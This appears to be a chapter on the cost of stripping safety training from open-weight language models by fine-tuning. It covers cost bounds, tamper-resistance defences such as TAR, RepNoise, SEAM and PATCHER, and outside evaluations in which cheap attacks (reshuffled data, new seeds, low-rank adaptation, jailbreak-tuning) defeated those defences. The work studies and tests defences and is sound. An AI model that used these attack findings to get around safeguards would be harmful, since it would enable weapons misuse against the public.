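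Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same recipe may work on one run and fail on the next. An attacker can discard the failures and keep trying. If checking whether a run worked adds little to the cost, the expected cost of success is the cost of one run divided by its probability of success. For example, if a run costs \$5 and works one time in ten, the expected cost is \$50. An attack that fails all three times a developer tries it may therefore still usually succeed within ten or twenty tries.

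### Why steps are a poor unit

Researchers often describe a model's resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. Steps are easy to count, but their cost depends on the size of the model and the amount of text in each step. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Suppose a GPU rents for \$3 an hour and sustains $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. An attacker who fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights, using eight examples of 256 tokens in each step, needs about $10^{17}$ operations for 1,000 steps. That takes five and a half minutes and costs about 27 cents. With 400 billion weights and 64 examples of 2,048 tokens per step, 1,000 steps take about 290 GPU-hours and cost about \$870, or 3,200 times as much.

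Even an accurate price for compute leaves out most of the work. Someone has to collect or write the data, choose the settings and notice when a run has gone wrong, and a count of steps in the final run omits the earlier runs that failed. Volkov's \$2.50, for example, covered only GPU time.

Skill is harder to convert into money than compute is. Multiplying hours by a wage probably understates the difficulty, because a person who wants a weapon can't openly advertise for a machine-learning engineer. ENISA uses points instead. In developing an attack, needing an expert instead of a layperson adds two points, as much as needing a week instead of less than an hour. This exchange rate between skill and time comes from evaluators' experience and industry advice, and nobody has measured one for fine-tuning.

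The USENIX talk *Cost of Attack* argued that having more of one resource can reduce an attacker's need for others, so a single total hides who can carry out the attack. A developer could avoid this by stating $B$ as a list of limits, such as \$1,000 of compute, 10,000 examples, a competent programmer and one week. An attack is within the bound only if it stays within all four. The bound could still be true if an expert could remove the model's refusals for one dollar, because an expert exceeds the limit on skill.

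NIST sets a stricter condition in its security categories for encryption that should resist quantum computers. Any attack must reach the threshold on every measure of computing effort that NIST considers relevant. The equivalent claim for a model, that every successful attack exceeds all four limits, would be much stronger, and a single cheap attack by an expert would refute it. NIST's measures are different ways of counting computation, though, whereas money and skill are separate resources that attackers have in different amounts. Publishing several bounds, perhaps one for a novice with a laptop and one for a funded laboratory, is probably more informative.

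The cost of finding an attack should also be stated separately from the cost of repeating it. ENISA distinguishes the two because a published script changes the risk to a device's owner, although its final score adds them together. Its rules also let the certification body decide when a technique is so well established that evaluators no longer count the effort of inventing it. With model weights, the cost of repetition matters most, since journalists can now repeat abliteration, which took researchers to invent. In the definition above, $c(a)$ is therefore only the cost of carrying out the attack.

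### What successful and failed attacks prove

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the modification cost, $C^* \le c(a)$, and later experiments cannot raise that limit unless the tests of compliance or usefulness were faulty. A failed attack sets no lower limit, because a different attack, or the same attack with different settings, may still succeed at the same or a much lower cost.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the same difficulty in computer security, where the aim is to prevent all unauthorised use. They called this a negative kind of requirement and said it is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. UL's testers avoid the problem by rating a safe only against the attack they made. NIST and the Common Criteria evaluators make claims about all attackers and rely on the quality of the search for attacks. A modification-cost bound also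 covers all attackers, so without a mathematical proof it depends on how well people have searched for attacks on the weights.

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer releases a model that scores 0.03 for harmfulness on requests for help with weapons. The developer sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.10 and $\delta$ at 10%, so an attack succeeds if it raises the score above 0.10 and leaves the model with more than 90% of its usefulness. GPUs cost \$3 an hour and a skilled person's time costs \$100 an hour. Testers try five attacks.

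| Attack | Steps | Compute | Data | Labour | Total | Harmfulness | Usefulness kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Short fine-tuning on public data | 200 | \$6 | \$0 | \$300 | \$306 | 0.06 | 98% | Fails |
| B. Direct edit of the weights | None | \$3 | \$0 | \$400 | \$403 | 0.35 | 70% | Fails |
| C. Long fine-tuning on public data | 5,000 | \$150 | \$0 | \$1,000 | \$1,150 | 0.08 | 95% | Fails |
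| D. Fine-tuning on custom data, 20 runs to find good settings | 1,000 per run | \$600 | \$400 | \$4,000 | \$5,000 | 0.62 | 94% | Succeeds |
| E. Long fine-tuning on a larger custom dataset | 5,000 | \$150 | \$4,000 | \$2,000 | \$6,150 | 0.71 | 96% | Succeeds |

The results show only that attacks A, B and C failed, and that the most expensive of them cost \$1,150. The developer can't conclude from this that altering the model costs more than \$1,150.

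Attack D shows that the \$1,150 the developer was ready to announce was far too high. Finding the attack cost \$5,000, mostly for the search. Anyone who has the dataset and settings needs only the one successful run, which takes ten GPU-hours (\$30) and perhaps two hours of labour (\$200). If the recipe works again, the attack costs \$230, less than any of the three attacks that failed. Since $c(a)$ is the cost of carrying out an attack, $C^*$ was at most \$230 from the start. If 100 people use the recipe, the average cost including the search is about \$278.

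Attack E costs more than D and produces a more harmful model, but it doesn't change our estimate of the minimum cost of passing the threshold, because D passed it for less. The step count is also misleading here, since the model withstood 5,000 steps in attack C but gave way after 1,000 in the successful run of D.

The strongest statement these results justify is therefore, "With a suitable recipe, a skilled person can make this model comply with requests for help with weapons for about \$230 or less, while it keeps 94% of its usefulness. Finding the recipe cost our testers \$5,000. Three other attacks, costing between \$306 and \$1,150, failed." This statement gives an upper limit on the cost and lists the failed attacks, but it gives no minimum. To claim that an attack must cost at least, say, \$100, the developer would have to argue that the testers would have found a cheaper one if it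 existed.

### When is a search for attacks good enough?

That argument depends on two probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability, before any testing, that an attack within the bound exists, and let $q$ be the probability that the testers would find it if it did. If they find nothing, the probability that one exists anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5. If the testers would find an existing attack 60% of the time, a failed search lowers the probability that one exists to 29%. If they would find it 95% of the time, the probability falls to 5%. So a developer who reports a failed search needs evidence that $q$ is high, and the number of attacks tried is poor evidence by itself.

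A hundred fine-tuning runs that differ only in their settings don't show whether an attacker could succeed another way, for example by editing the weights directly. The attack that needs the fewest resources sets the modification cost, much as the weakest algorithm sets the strength of an encryption system, so a search should include different kinds of attack before it repeats any one of them many times. Even then, the search covers only the kinds of attack that people already know. Nobody testing a model in 2022 would have tried to remove a refusal direction, which researchers described only in 2024.

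Testers can check that their attacks are competent by running them on an unprotected version of the same model. If an attack fails on both versions, the tester probably did something wrong, and the failure isn't evidence that the defence works. Zloczower and colleagues make this comparison for every protected model they attack. The comparison shows whether an attack works at all, but an attack that succeeds against the unprotected model may still be a poor one for the protected model, which might need different settings or data.

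Testers can also check whether more effort would have changed the result. Carlini and colleagues, cited by Zloczower and colleagues, advise researchers who test image classifiers and similar systems to plot success against the number of attack iterations and confirm that doubling the iterations doesn't help. Few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. For fine-tuning, this means tracking harmfulness and usefulness throughout a long run and publishing the whole curve. If harmfulness is still rising when the run ends, the testers stopped too early. A flat curve favours the developer but isn't conclusive, because a defence might create a stretch where training makes almost no progress before harmfulness starts to climb. Zloczower and colleagues suggest that some defences may work, and wear out, this way.

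It also matters who is searching. An outside team rewarded for success has more reason to continue after a few failures than a developer who wants to release the model. The testers also need to know how the defence works. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against relying on a secret design because designers can't realistically keep one secret in a widely distributed system, and anyone can download an open-weight model. If testers fail because they don't know which layers the defence changed, their failure may only reflect the time needed to identify those layers.

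The developer could try to measure $q$ directly by planting weaknesses. It could prepare ten copies of the model, each with a different low-effort way to restore compliance, and count how many the testers find. If they find six, $q$ is roughly 0.6 for weaknesses of that sort. But the developer can plant only weaknesses that somebody has already thought of, so the result probably overstates how well the testers would do against an unfamiliar one.

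Evidence about the model can lower $p$ before the search begins. If the model has never learned how to make a weapon, an attacker has to supply that knowledge, which may take some minimum amount of work. If the developer has only trained the model to refuse more persistently, the knowledge is still in its weights, which raises $p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 instead of 0.5. If testers had a 60% chance of finding an existing attack, their failure to find one still leaves a 78% probability that one exists. If they had a 95% chance, the probability is 31%.

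## How does tamper-resistant training try to raise the cost of modification?

To claim a worthwhile bound on the cost of modification, a developer has to do more than ordinary refusal training before releasing the weights. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as training a model so that adapting it to a harmful task takes so much compute, data and talent that an attacker "would rather start from scratch", while people with legitimate uses can adapt it as easily as before. Starting from scratch is also the most that any protection can force on an attacker, since somebody who could train a harmful model for a million dollars would never pay more than that to alter somebody else's.

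Henderson and colleagues define two ways to make a model harder to modify, neither of which covers the expertise an attacker needs. The model can learn less from each harmful example, which hinders an attacker who has little data and can't easily get more, or it can learn more slowly, which hinders an attacker who is short of compute.

Their attacker looks for the best procedure in a fixed set, which contains ordinary fine-tuning and a search over its settings. They leave more advanced procedures to later work. The resulting bound holds only for attacks in that set, and each method below has a similar restriction.

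Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that the simulated attacker makes little progress. In a small experiment, it largely prevented a BERT-style model, an older kind of language model used mostly to classify text, from being fine-tuned to identify people's gender, while the model could still learn to classify their professions. Simpler adversarial training, without the simulated fine-tuning, did not achieve this. The experiment was very different from protecting a chat model that might help with weapons, but later methods adopted the idea of simulating the attack during training.

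### Two strategies and four formulas

An attacker needs a model that is both compliant and useful, and Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by which of these they try to prevent. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to stop harmful fine-tuning from making the model compliant. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the fine-tuning make the model compliant but is designed to ruin its general ability in the process.

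Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. Each training step therefore moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the learning rate controls the size of the step.

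Let $w$ be the model's weights. $L_s(w)$ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests, $L_c(w)$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, and $L_h(w)$ is the loss on harmful answers, which the attacker wants to lower. Every defence in the survey includes the usual safety-training loss, $L_{\text{align}}(w) = L_s(w) + L_c(w)$, because without $L_c$ the model would be useless. Zloczower and colleagues find four patterns in what the defences add to this loss.

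A robust-alignment basin is a region around the released weights in which the model keeps refusing:

$$\max_{v \in V} L_{\text{align}}(w + v) + \lambda L_c(w).$$

Here $v$ is a change to the model, $V$ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, and $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary ability counts. The maximum selects the most damaging change in $V$, so the developer trains the model to behave well even after that change. Vaccine, one of six defences with this pattern, disturbs the activations at every layer by a bounded amount during refusal training. Others disturb the weights.

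This pattern assumes that the attacker doesn't move the model very far. Suppose $V$ contains every change to the weights of length 0.5 or less, and the developer has found the worst one and made it harmless. If each step of an attack moves the weights by at most 0.001, the attacker needs at least 500 steps to leave the protected region. With a learning rate ten times as high, 50 steps may be enough. A limit on distance therefore sets a minimum number of steps only for a given learning rate, and the attacker chooses the learning rate. In practice, developers also find the worst change only approximately.

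Harmful-information removal targets what the model's activations contain:

$$L_{\text{align}}(w) - \beta L_h(w) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(w; D_h).$$

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on harmful answers, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. $D_h$ contains the developer's harmful examples. $R_{\text{purge}}$, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes any usable structure left in the activations when the model processes those examples. RepNoise is the main method of this kind. The approach assumes that the developer's examples resemble what the attacker wants and that the attacker can't easily rebuild the missing structure.

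A look-ahead defence rehearses the attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(w) + \lambda R(w'), \qquad w' = \text{SimAttack}(w; D_h).$$

SimAttack is a simulated attack, usually a short run of fine-tuning on $D_h$, that produces weights $w'$. The penalty $R$ encodes the property the developer wants the attacked model to have. Booster simulates a single step and penalises any drop in the harmful loss, which is a form of anchoring. CTRAP also simulates one step, but it uses a form of self-destruction, training the resulting model to produce a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. MLAC and TAR simulate longer attacks. All of these methods assume that the real attack will resemble the simulated one in length, data and method.

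A coupling trap ties harmful learning to the loss of ordinary ability without simulating an attack:

$$L_{\text{align}}(w) + L_{\text{couple}}(w; D_h, D_c),$$

where $D_c$ is a set of ordinary examples and $L_{\text{couple}}$ is low when getting better at $D_h$ makes the model worse at $D_c$. SDD does this through its training data. It teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else, so a question about nerve agents might get a good explanation of how to prune roses. The hope is that an attacker who trains away this habit also damages the model's ability to follow instructions. This assumes that the attacker can't break the link, or repair the damage, at a low cost. SEAM, the other coupling trap in the survey, works on the gradients directly.

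### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, to keep hazardous knowledge out of its answers and to keep it refusing harmful requests.

1. Install an ordinary safeguard. The developer trains the model so that each token of hazardous text produces activations pointing in a random direction fixed for that token, while predictions on harmless text stay good.
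2. Attack a copy of the model. This is the inner loop, a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps. The attacks vary in their data and learning rate, and some train on harmless text before turning to hazardous text.
3. Examine the attacked copy at several points, for example after every fourth step, and calculate the gradient $g_{\text{TR}}$ of a tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the attack has failed.
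4. Calculate a second gradient, $g_{\text{retain}}$, from harmless text, to protect the model's general ability.
5. Use both gradients to update the original model, discard the copy and start again. This is the outer loop, which Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 times.

The update in the last step is

$$w_i = w_{i-1} - \eta\,(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}}),$$

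where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between resistance and ability. Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 for resistance and 1 for ability.

In the third step, TAR uses a shortcut that treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights. It calculates which way the attacked weights should move and moves the original weights that way. Calculating exactly how a small change to the original weights would affect the copy after 64 steps would mean tracing the change through every step, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

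The retained-ability term comes from a loss with two parts,

$$L_{\text{retain}}(w) = L_{\text{LM}}(w, x) + \lVert h_w(x) - h_{w_0}(x) \rVert^2.$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text $x$. The second part measures how far the model's activations on that text, $h_w(x)$, have drifted from $h_{w_0}(x)$, the activations it had after the first step. Without the second part, the model's score on general knowledge fell about five percentage points further.

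The choice of tamper-resistance loss made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, as MLAC does, that loss shot up during the first few simulated steps and then came back down. They had more success training for high entropy, where the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. By the end of that training, the simulated attacks failed from start to finish. For refusals, they used a loss that is low when the attacked copy still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer.

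They then tested the knowledge safeguard with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. The table gives average accuracy on the WMDP questions before and after the attacks; random guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge from a trained model, and the MMLU scores leave out subjects close to the hazardous one.

| Subject | Undefended model | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | MMLU, undefended and TAR |
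|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 57.7% | 24.0%, 31.3% | 67.3%, 54.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 44.6% | 29.2%, 27.6% | 68.2%, 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 39.9% | 26.3%, 29.5% | 68.2%, 55.8% |

The protection also held for more steps than were rehearsed. In one 1,000-step attack aimed at biology, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about $e^{-7}$, less than one in a thousand. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the rehearsal between 8 and 64 steps, longer rehearsals generally kept the attacker's loss high for longer.

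Averaging over attacks overstates a defence's strength, though, because the modification cost depends on the cheapest attack that works. Two of the 28 attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes low-rank adaptation, and Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR is not robust to them. If those attacks ran for the default 1,000 steps, their compute would cost about 27 cents by the earlier rule of thumb with eight short examples per step, or a little over \$2 with 64. On this evidence, the TAR model's modification cost may be no more than a few dollars of compute, plus the cost of data and labour.

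Tamirisa and colleagues think future work could easily fix this weakness, and they have some evidence that TAR can be patched. Earlier versions failed against attacks that trained on harmless text before hazardous text. Once they added a 64-step version of this attack to the rehearsals, accuracy after a 1,000-step version fell from 63.9% to 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. But a developer can add an attack to the rehearsals only after thinking of it, and can't patch copies already downloaded. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance.

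The protection also lowered the model's MMLU score in the biology experiment by 18%. This loss affects every user, even if nobody attacks the model. The drop is also larger than the 10% loss at which Hossain and colleagues would call an attack a failure, although they used the harder MMLU-Pro. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 1 instead of 4, the MMLU score was 62.5%, but biology accuracy after the attacks rose to 40.8%. Legitimate fine-tuning still worked. After 800 steps on economics texts, the biology-protected model's score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its hazardous biology score stayed at 24.0%.

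These results concern knowledge, but a weights-level claim about refusing concerns a propensity, and TAR did much less to preserve refusals. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama model. That gap of nine percentage points is hardly enough to support a developer's claim about refusals. The MT-Bench score for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

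Training also took a lot of compute. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight A100 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running 750 rounds with one 64-step attack per round takes 48,000 simulated steps. Simulating 1,000-step attacks instead would take 750,000, while an attacker can go from 1,000 steps to 2,000 just by running fine-tuning for longer. Tamirisa and colleagues state that they assume an attacker with a bounded amount of compute, "such as fine-tuning for 500 steps", far less than it took to pretrain the model. Other researchers have since tested TAR against attackers who don't keep to the settings its developers chose.

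### RepNoise: removing what the attacker would use

Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise in *Representation Noising* (2024), a method that tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would draw on. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), RepNoise trains the model to get worse at predicting harmful answers, keep its performance on harmless tasks, and produce activations closer to random noise on harmful text. It does this layer by layer, so that the information doesn't survive deeper in the model.

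To compare activations with noise, RepNoise uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If $a$ and $a'$ are activations from harmful text, $n$ and $n'$ are samples of noise, and $k$ is a function that scores how similar two samples are, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(n,n')] - 2E[k(a,n)],$$

where $E$ means the average. The result is zero when activations are as similar to noise as they are to one another. If RepNoise achieved this perfectly at some layer, the later layers could not tell one harmful text from another, and a gradient calculated from harmful examples would contain little to learn from. The attacker would then have to teach the model the material again. Filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data has a similar purpose, but RepNoise works on a model that has already learned the material.

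Rosati and colleagues tested variants of the method and found that the number of harmful examples strongly affected the quality of the defence, while training on the same examples several times seemed to make it worse. Training was also less stable when they applied the noise to the harmful questions as well as the answers, because the model needs to understand a question in order to refuse it. They therefore applied the noise only to the answers.

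The relevant activations may still hold information if an attacker's harmful texts differ from the developer's. A developer who used RepNoise would therefore have to show that the examples cover the harm in the claim, and a broad collection of offensive or illegal requests may cover little of the technical biology behind a weapon. When Tamirisa and colleagues ran their five refusal attacks on a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B, jailbreak prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time. This is only weak evidence about how RepNoise compares with TAR, because TAR is their own method and they tested it on a different base model.

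### SEAM: making the attack ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Yuhui Wang, Rongyi Zhu and Ting Wang, 2025) describes a self-destruction method called SEAM. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model to make these gradients as close to opposite in direction as possible by minimising the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and $-1$ when they are opposite.

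A short calculation shows why this should hurt an attacker. One step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights from $w$ to $w - \eta g_h$. For a small step, the loss on ordinary tasks becomes approximately

$$L_c(w - \eta g_h) \approx L_c(w) - \eta\, \lVert g_h \rVert \lVert g_c \rVert \cos(g_h, g_c).$$

When the cosine is negative, the second term adds to the loss, so the model gets worse at everything else as it gets better at harmful answers. In a hypothetical case where the gradients have lengths 2 and 1, the cosine is $-0.5$ and the learning rate is 0.01, each step raises the ordinary loss by 0.01. If nothing else changed, 100 steps would raise it by 1, and the model would on average give the correct next token about 37% of its earlier probability.

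Ten steps would raise it by only 0.1, which an attacker might not notice. A handful of steps can be enough to undo refusal training, so SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers before release. The attacker then needs more steps, and each extra step does more damage. Calculating exactly how to change the angle between two gradients would require second derivatives of the loss, which take a great deal of computation for a large model, so SEAM uses an approximation that avoids them.

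The calculation applies near the released weights, where the developer measured the gradients. It also describes an attacker who trains only on harmful examples and does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities. SEAM relies on the gradients staying opposed as the weights move, and on attackers who do try to preserve those abilities either failing or succeeding only with great effort.

A bound that relies on self-destruction is also especially sensitive to which test of usefulness is used, since harmful fine-tuning might ruin the model's ability in mathematics but not in biology.

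### PATCHER: longer rehearsals at a lower price

TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update, so simulating long attacks takes a lot of computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by a group including researchers from Tsinghua University and Georgia Tech, proposes PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times. PATCHER came out in June 2026 and isn't among the fifteen defences in the survey, but it is effectively a look-ahead defence.

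The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the result. The difference, $v$, is called the attack vector. The developer then trains the original model for 1,000 steps on safe answers, including refusals, to minimise

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(w + v) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(w).$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on those safe answers, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.5, sets the weighting between the model as it would be after the attack and the model as released. After 1,000 defence steps, the developer makes a new attack vector and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in all. This takes $15 \times 300 = 4{,}500$ attack steps, whereas a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

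The researchers give a mathematical reason for making the rehearsal longer. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error between the gradient PATCHER uses and the one that would best protect the model after the real attack. When $\sigma$ is below 1, a small enough training step is sure to help. Their result is that

$$\sigma \le \eta\,\bigl(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\bigr) + O(\eta^2).$$

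$T_{\text{test}}$ and $T_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of steps in the real and rehearsed attacks. $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change as the weights move, $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one, and $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that hardly matter when the learning rate $\eta$ is small. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term. The first remains even when the two attacks are equally long, and it grows with the length of the real attack, so the guarantee weakens as the attack continues. The formula also assumes that the attacker uses the developer's harmful data and learning rate. The result helps explain the design, but it does not establish the minimum resources an attack requires.

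A second result shows that reusing a vector adds only a small error, proportional to $\eta^2$ and to the number of times the developer reuses it. Experiments partly support this. Attack success after fine-tuning rose from 8.8% when the developer replaced the vector every 200 steps to 11.0% at every 500 steps, but it reached 18.2% at every 1,000.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers started with the version without safety training, taught it to follow instructions, and then gave it either ordinary refusal training or PATCHER. Their standard attack trained the model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. They ran this attack with harmful examples from each of three collections and measured its success on three sets of requests. Each cell gives averages over five runs, first for ordinary refusal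 training and then for PATCHER.

| Source of the attacker's harmful data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0%, 18.2% | 38.8%, 18.1% | 58.6%, 26.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4%, 37.1% | 29.8%, 18.8% | 66.6%, 47.8% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1%, 71.4% | 25.2%, 15.7% | 71.1%, 57.3% |

PATCHER simulated attacks during training with harmful examples from BeaverTails, though not the same ones that the test attack used. When the test attacker also drew on BeaverTails, attack success on AdvBench fell from 56.0% to 18.2%, which is the paper's headline reduction of 67.5%. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO, it fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the ordinary model. PATCHER did somewhat better against Toxic-DPO on the other two sets of requests. An attacker can pick any dataset, so the Toxic-DPO results are more informative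 for a bound.

Even the favourable result depends on which model judges the answers. The figures in the table are based on ratings by Qwen3-Max, a language model that scored each answer from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as harmful. The researchers repeated the BeaverTails attack comparison with four other models as judges. PATCHER still did better than ordinary refusal training with each judge, but on AdvBench its advantage shrank from 38 percentage points to between 5.5 and 9.2. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, for instance, attack success was 29.2% without PATCHER and 20.5% with it. PATCHER probably helps against this attack, but the size of the benefit is much less certain than the main table suggests.

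Protection was also weaker on the larger models. After the BeaverTails attack, attack success on AdvBench was 33.1% for a protected Qwen3-4B and 56.4% for a protected Llama3-8B, compared with 56.2% and 90.7% after ordinary refusal training. These models come from different families, so size may not be the reason. Still, a developer can't assume the 18.2% holds for a bigger model without testing it.

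The researchers also tested PATCHER against attacks that its training had not simulated. Replacing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, moved average attack success from about 21% to between 4.0% and 44.9%, depending on the replacement. A different training loss raised it above 40%, and low-rank adaptation with a higher learning rate raised it above 60%. Attacking with more distinct training examples also weakened the defence. Running the attack for longer on the same examples did not close the gap between PATCHER and ordinary refusal training, at least over the lengths they tried. PATCHER therefore seems less sensitive to the number of steps than to the attacker's choice of data and training method, so a bound stated in steps would miss the larger risk.

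PATCHER requires fairly little compute from the developer. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary refusal training and 2.5 hours for the researchers' version of TAR. A second version, which runs the attack and defence at the same time on separate GPUs, took 1.55 hours. But the attacks also required little compute. If the examples averaged 256 tokens, the standard attack on the 1.5-billion-weight model would need about a minute on the GPU assumed earlier, which would cost roughly five cents.

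## Do the reported costs hold when others attack the models?

The people who designed these defences also chose most of the attacks they tested them against. When other researchers attack the same defences, they usually succeed with much less effort than the original papers suggest. According to Casper and colleagues' review, papers that propose defences often report that a model withstands harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The longest the reviewers know of a defence lasting against a second team's attacks is several hundred steps. Part of the gap comes from the units, since 10,000 examples make 1,250 steps at eight examples per step. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 500 steps on a model with 8 billion weights cost between 14 cents and \$9 in compute, depending on how much text each step contains.

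### Repeating the original attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the protected models that the developers had released. They attacked the models only with fine-tuning, mostly in settings that the developers claimed the safeguards could withstand. They compare this limited scope to a safe's TL-15 rating.

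The RepNoise developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues reproduced this result with the same code, data and settings. The original attack always presented the examples in the same order, so they then changed only the order, running the attack five times with the examples shuffled differently each time. At two of the learning rates the developers had used, the most successful of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat.

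An attacker who fails with one shuffle of the examples can try another. If the examples average 256 tokens, one pass through 10,000 of them takes about six minutes of GPU time and costs 30 cents, so all five runs cost about \$1.50.

An appendix to *Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, had already reported the same instability. With one random seed, the defence held for three passes through the data at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, while with another it failed after a single pass at the same rate. The main paper omits averages over seeds because the method was so sensitive. The appendix also describes an attack with a higher learning rate that defeated the defence and raised the harmfulness score to 0.74.

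For TAR, Qi and colleagues tested only the version meant to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of the model's answers, because TAR's developers had reported only a marginal benefit for refusals. They ran three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, and again changing the random seed was enough to make the defence fail. They also tried other small changes, such as a different implementation of the training software, a learning rate that rises and then falls, a slightly different prompt format in the test, and fine-tuning on harmless biology text that TAR's training had aimed to preserve. Across the two defences, such changes overturned conclusions from the original tests.

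Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem with the seeds and traced it to a fault in a widely used software library that replaced the user's chosen seed with a default. When they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different data orders, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run and then varied between runs. They now report averages over three seeds. Qi and colleagues had also found that certain inputs could get around the safeguard, and Tamirisa and colleagues say this weakness disappeared after they cleaned the training data and trained new models.

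The reply from Tamirisa and colleagues is somewhat persuasive, because TAR trains against simulated attacks of only 64 steps and yet resisted attacks about eight times as long. But they also weakened their claim. In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and in the abstract of the 2025 conference version they changed "thousands" to "hundreds".

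### Searching for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a set of software tools that searches for effective attack settings instead of taking them from a defence's own paper. They tested 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on harmful data and changes to the model's activations. The search made 40 attempts for each combination of model and attack, 7,560 in all. For each combination, they kept the attempt that made the model most harmful without lowering its MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%.

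For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts designed to get around refusals, produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models. Plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with low-rank adaptation, so a defence that blocked only the most damaging attack would do little to lower the scores.

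Five of the models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hossain and colleagues used the weights each defence's developers had released, so mistakes in reimplementing the defences can't explain the results. Under the worst attack, the unprotected model scored 0.88, and a model protected by CRL, a defence that trains harmful and harmless activations apart, scored 0.87. TAR did best in this comparison, with a worst score 0.12 below the unprotected model's, or about 0.76. If a developer sets the tolerated level $\varepsilon$ at 0.10, as in the earlier worked example, all five protected models violate the bound.

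TAR's small advantage came with a large drop in performance. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the unprotected model scored about 45%. Eight of those 27 lost percentage points came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues measured the 10% limit from each model's own starting score, so an attack on the TAR model had to preserve only about 16% accuracy to count.

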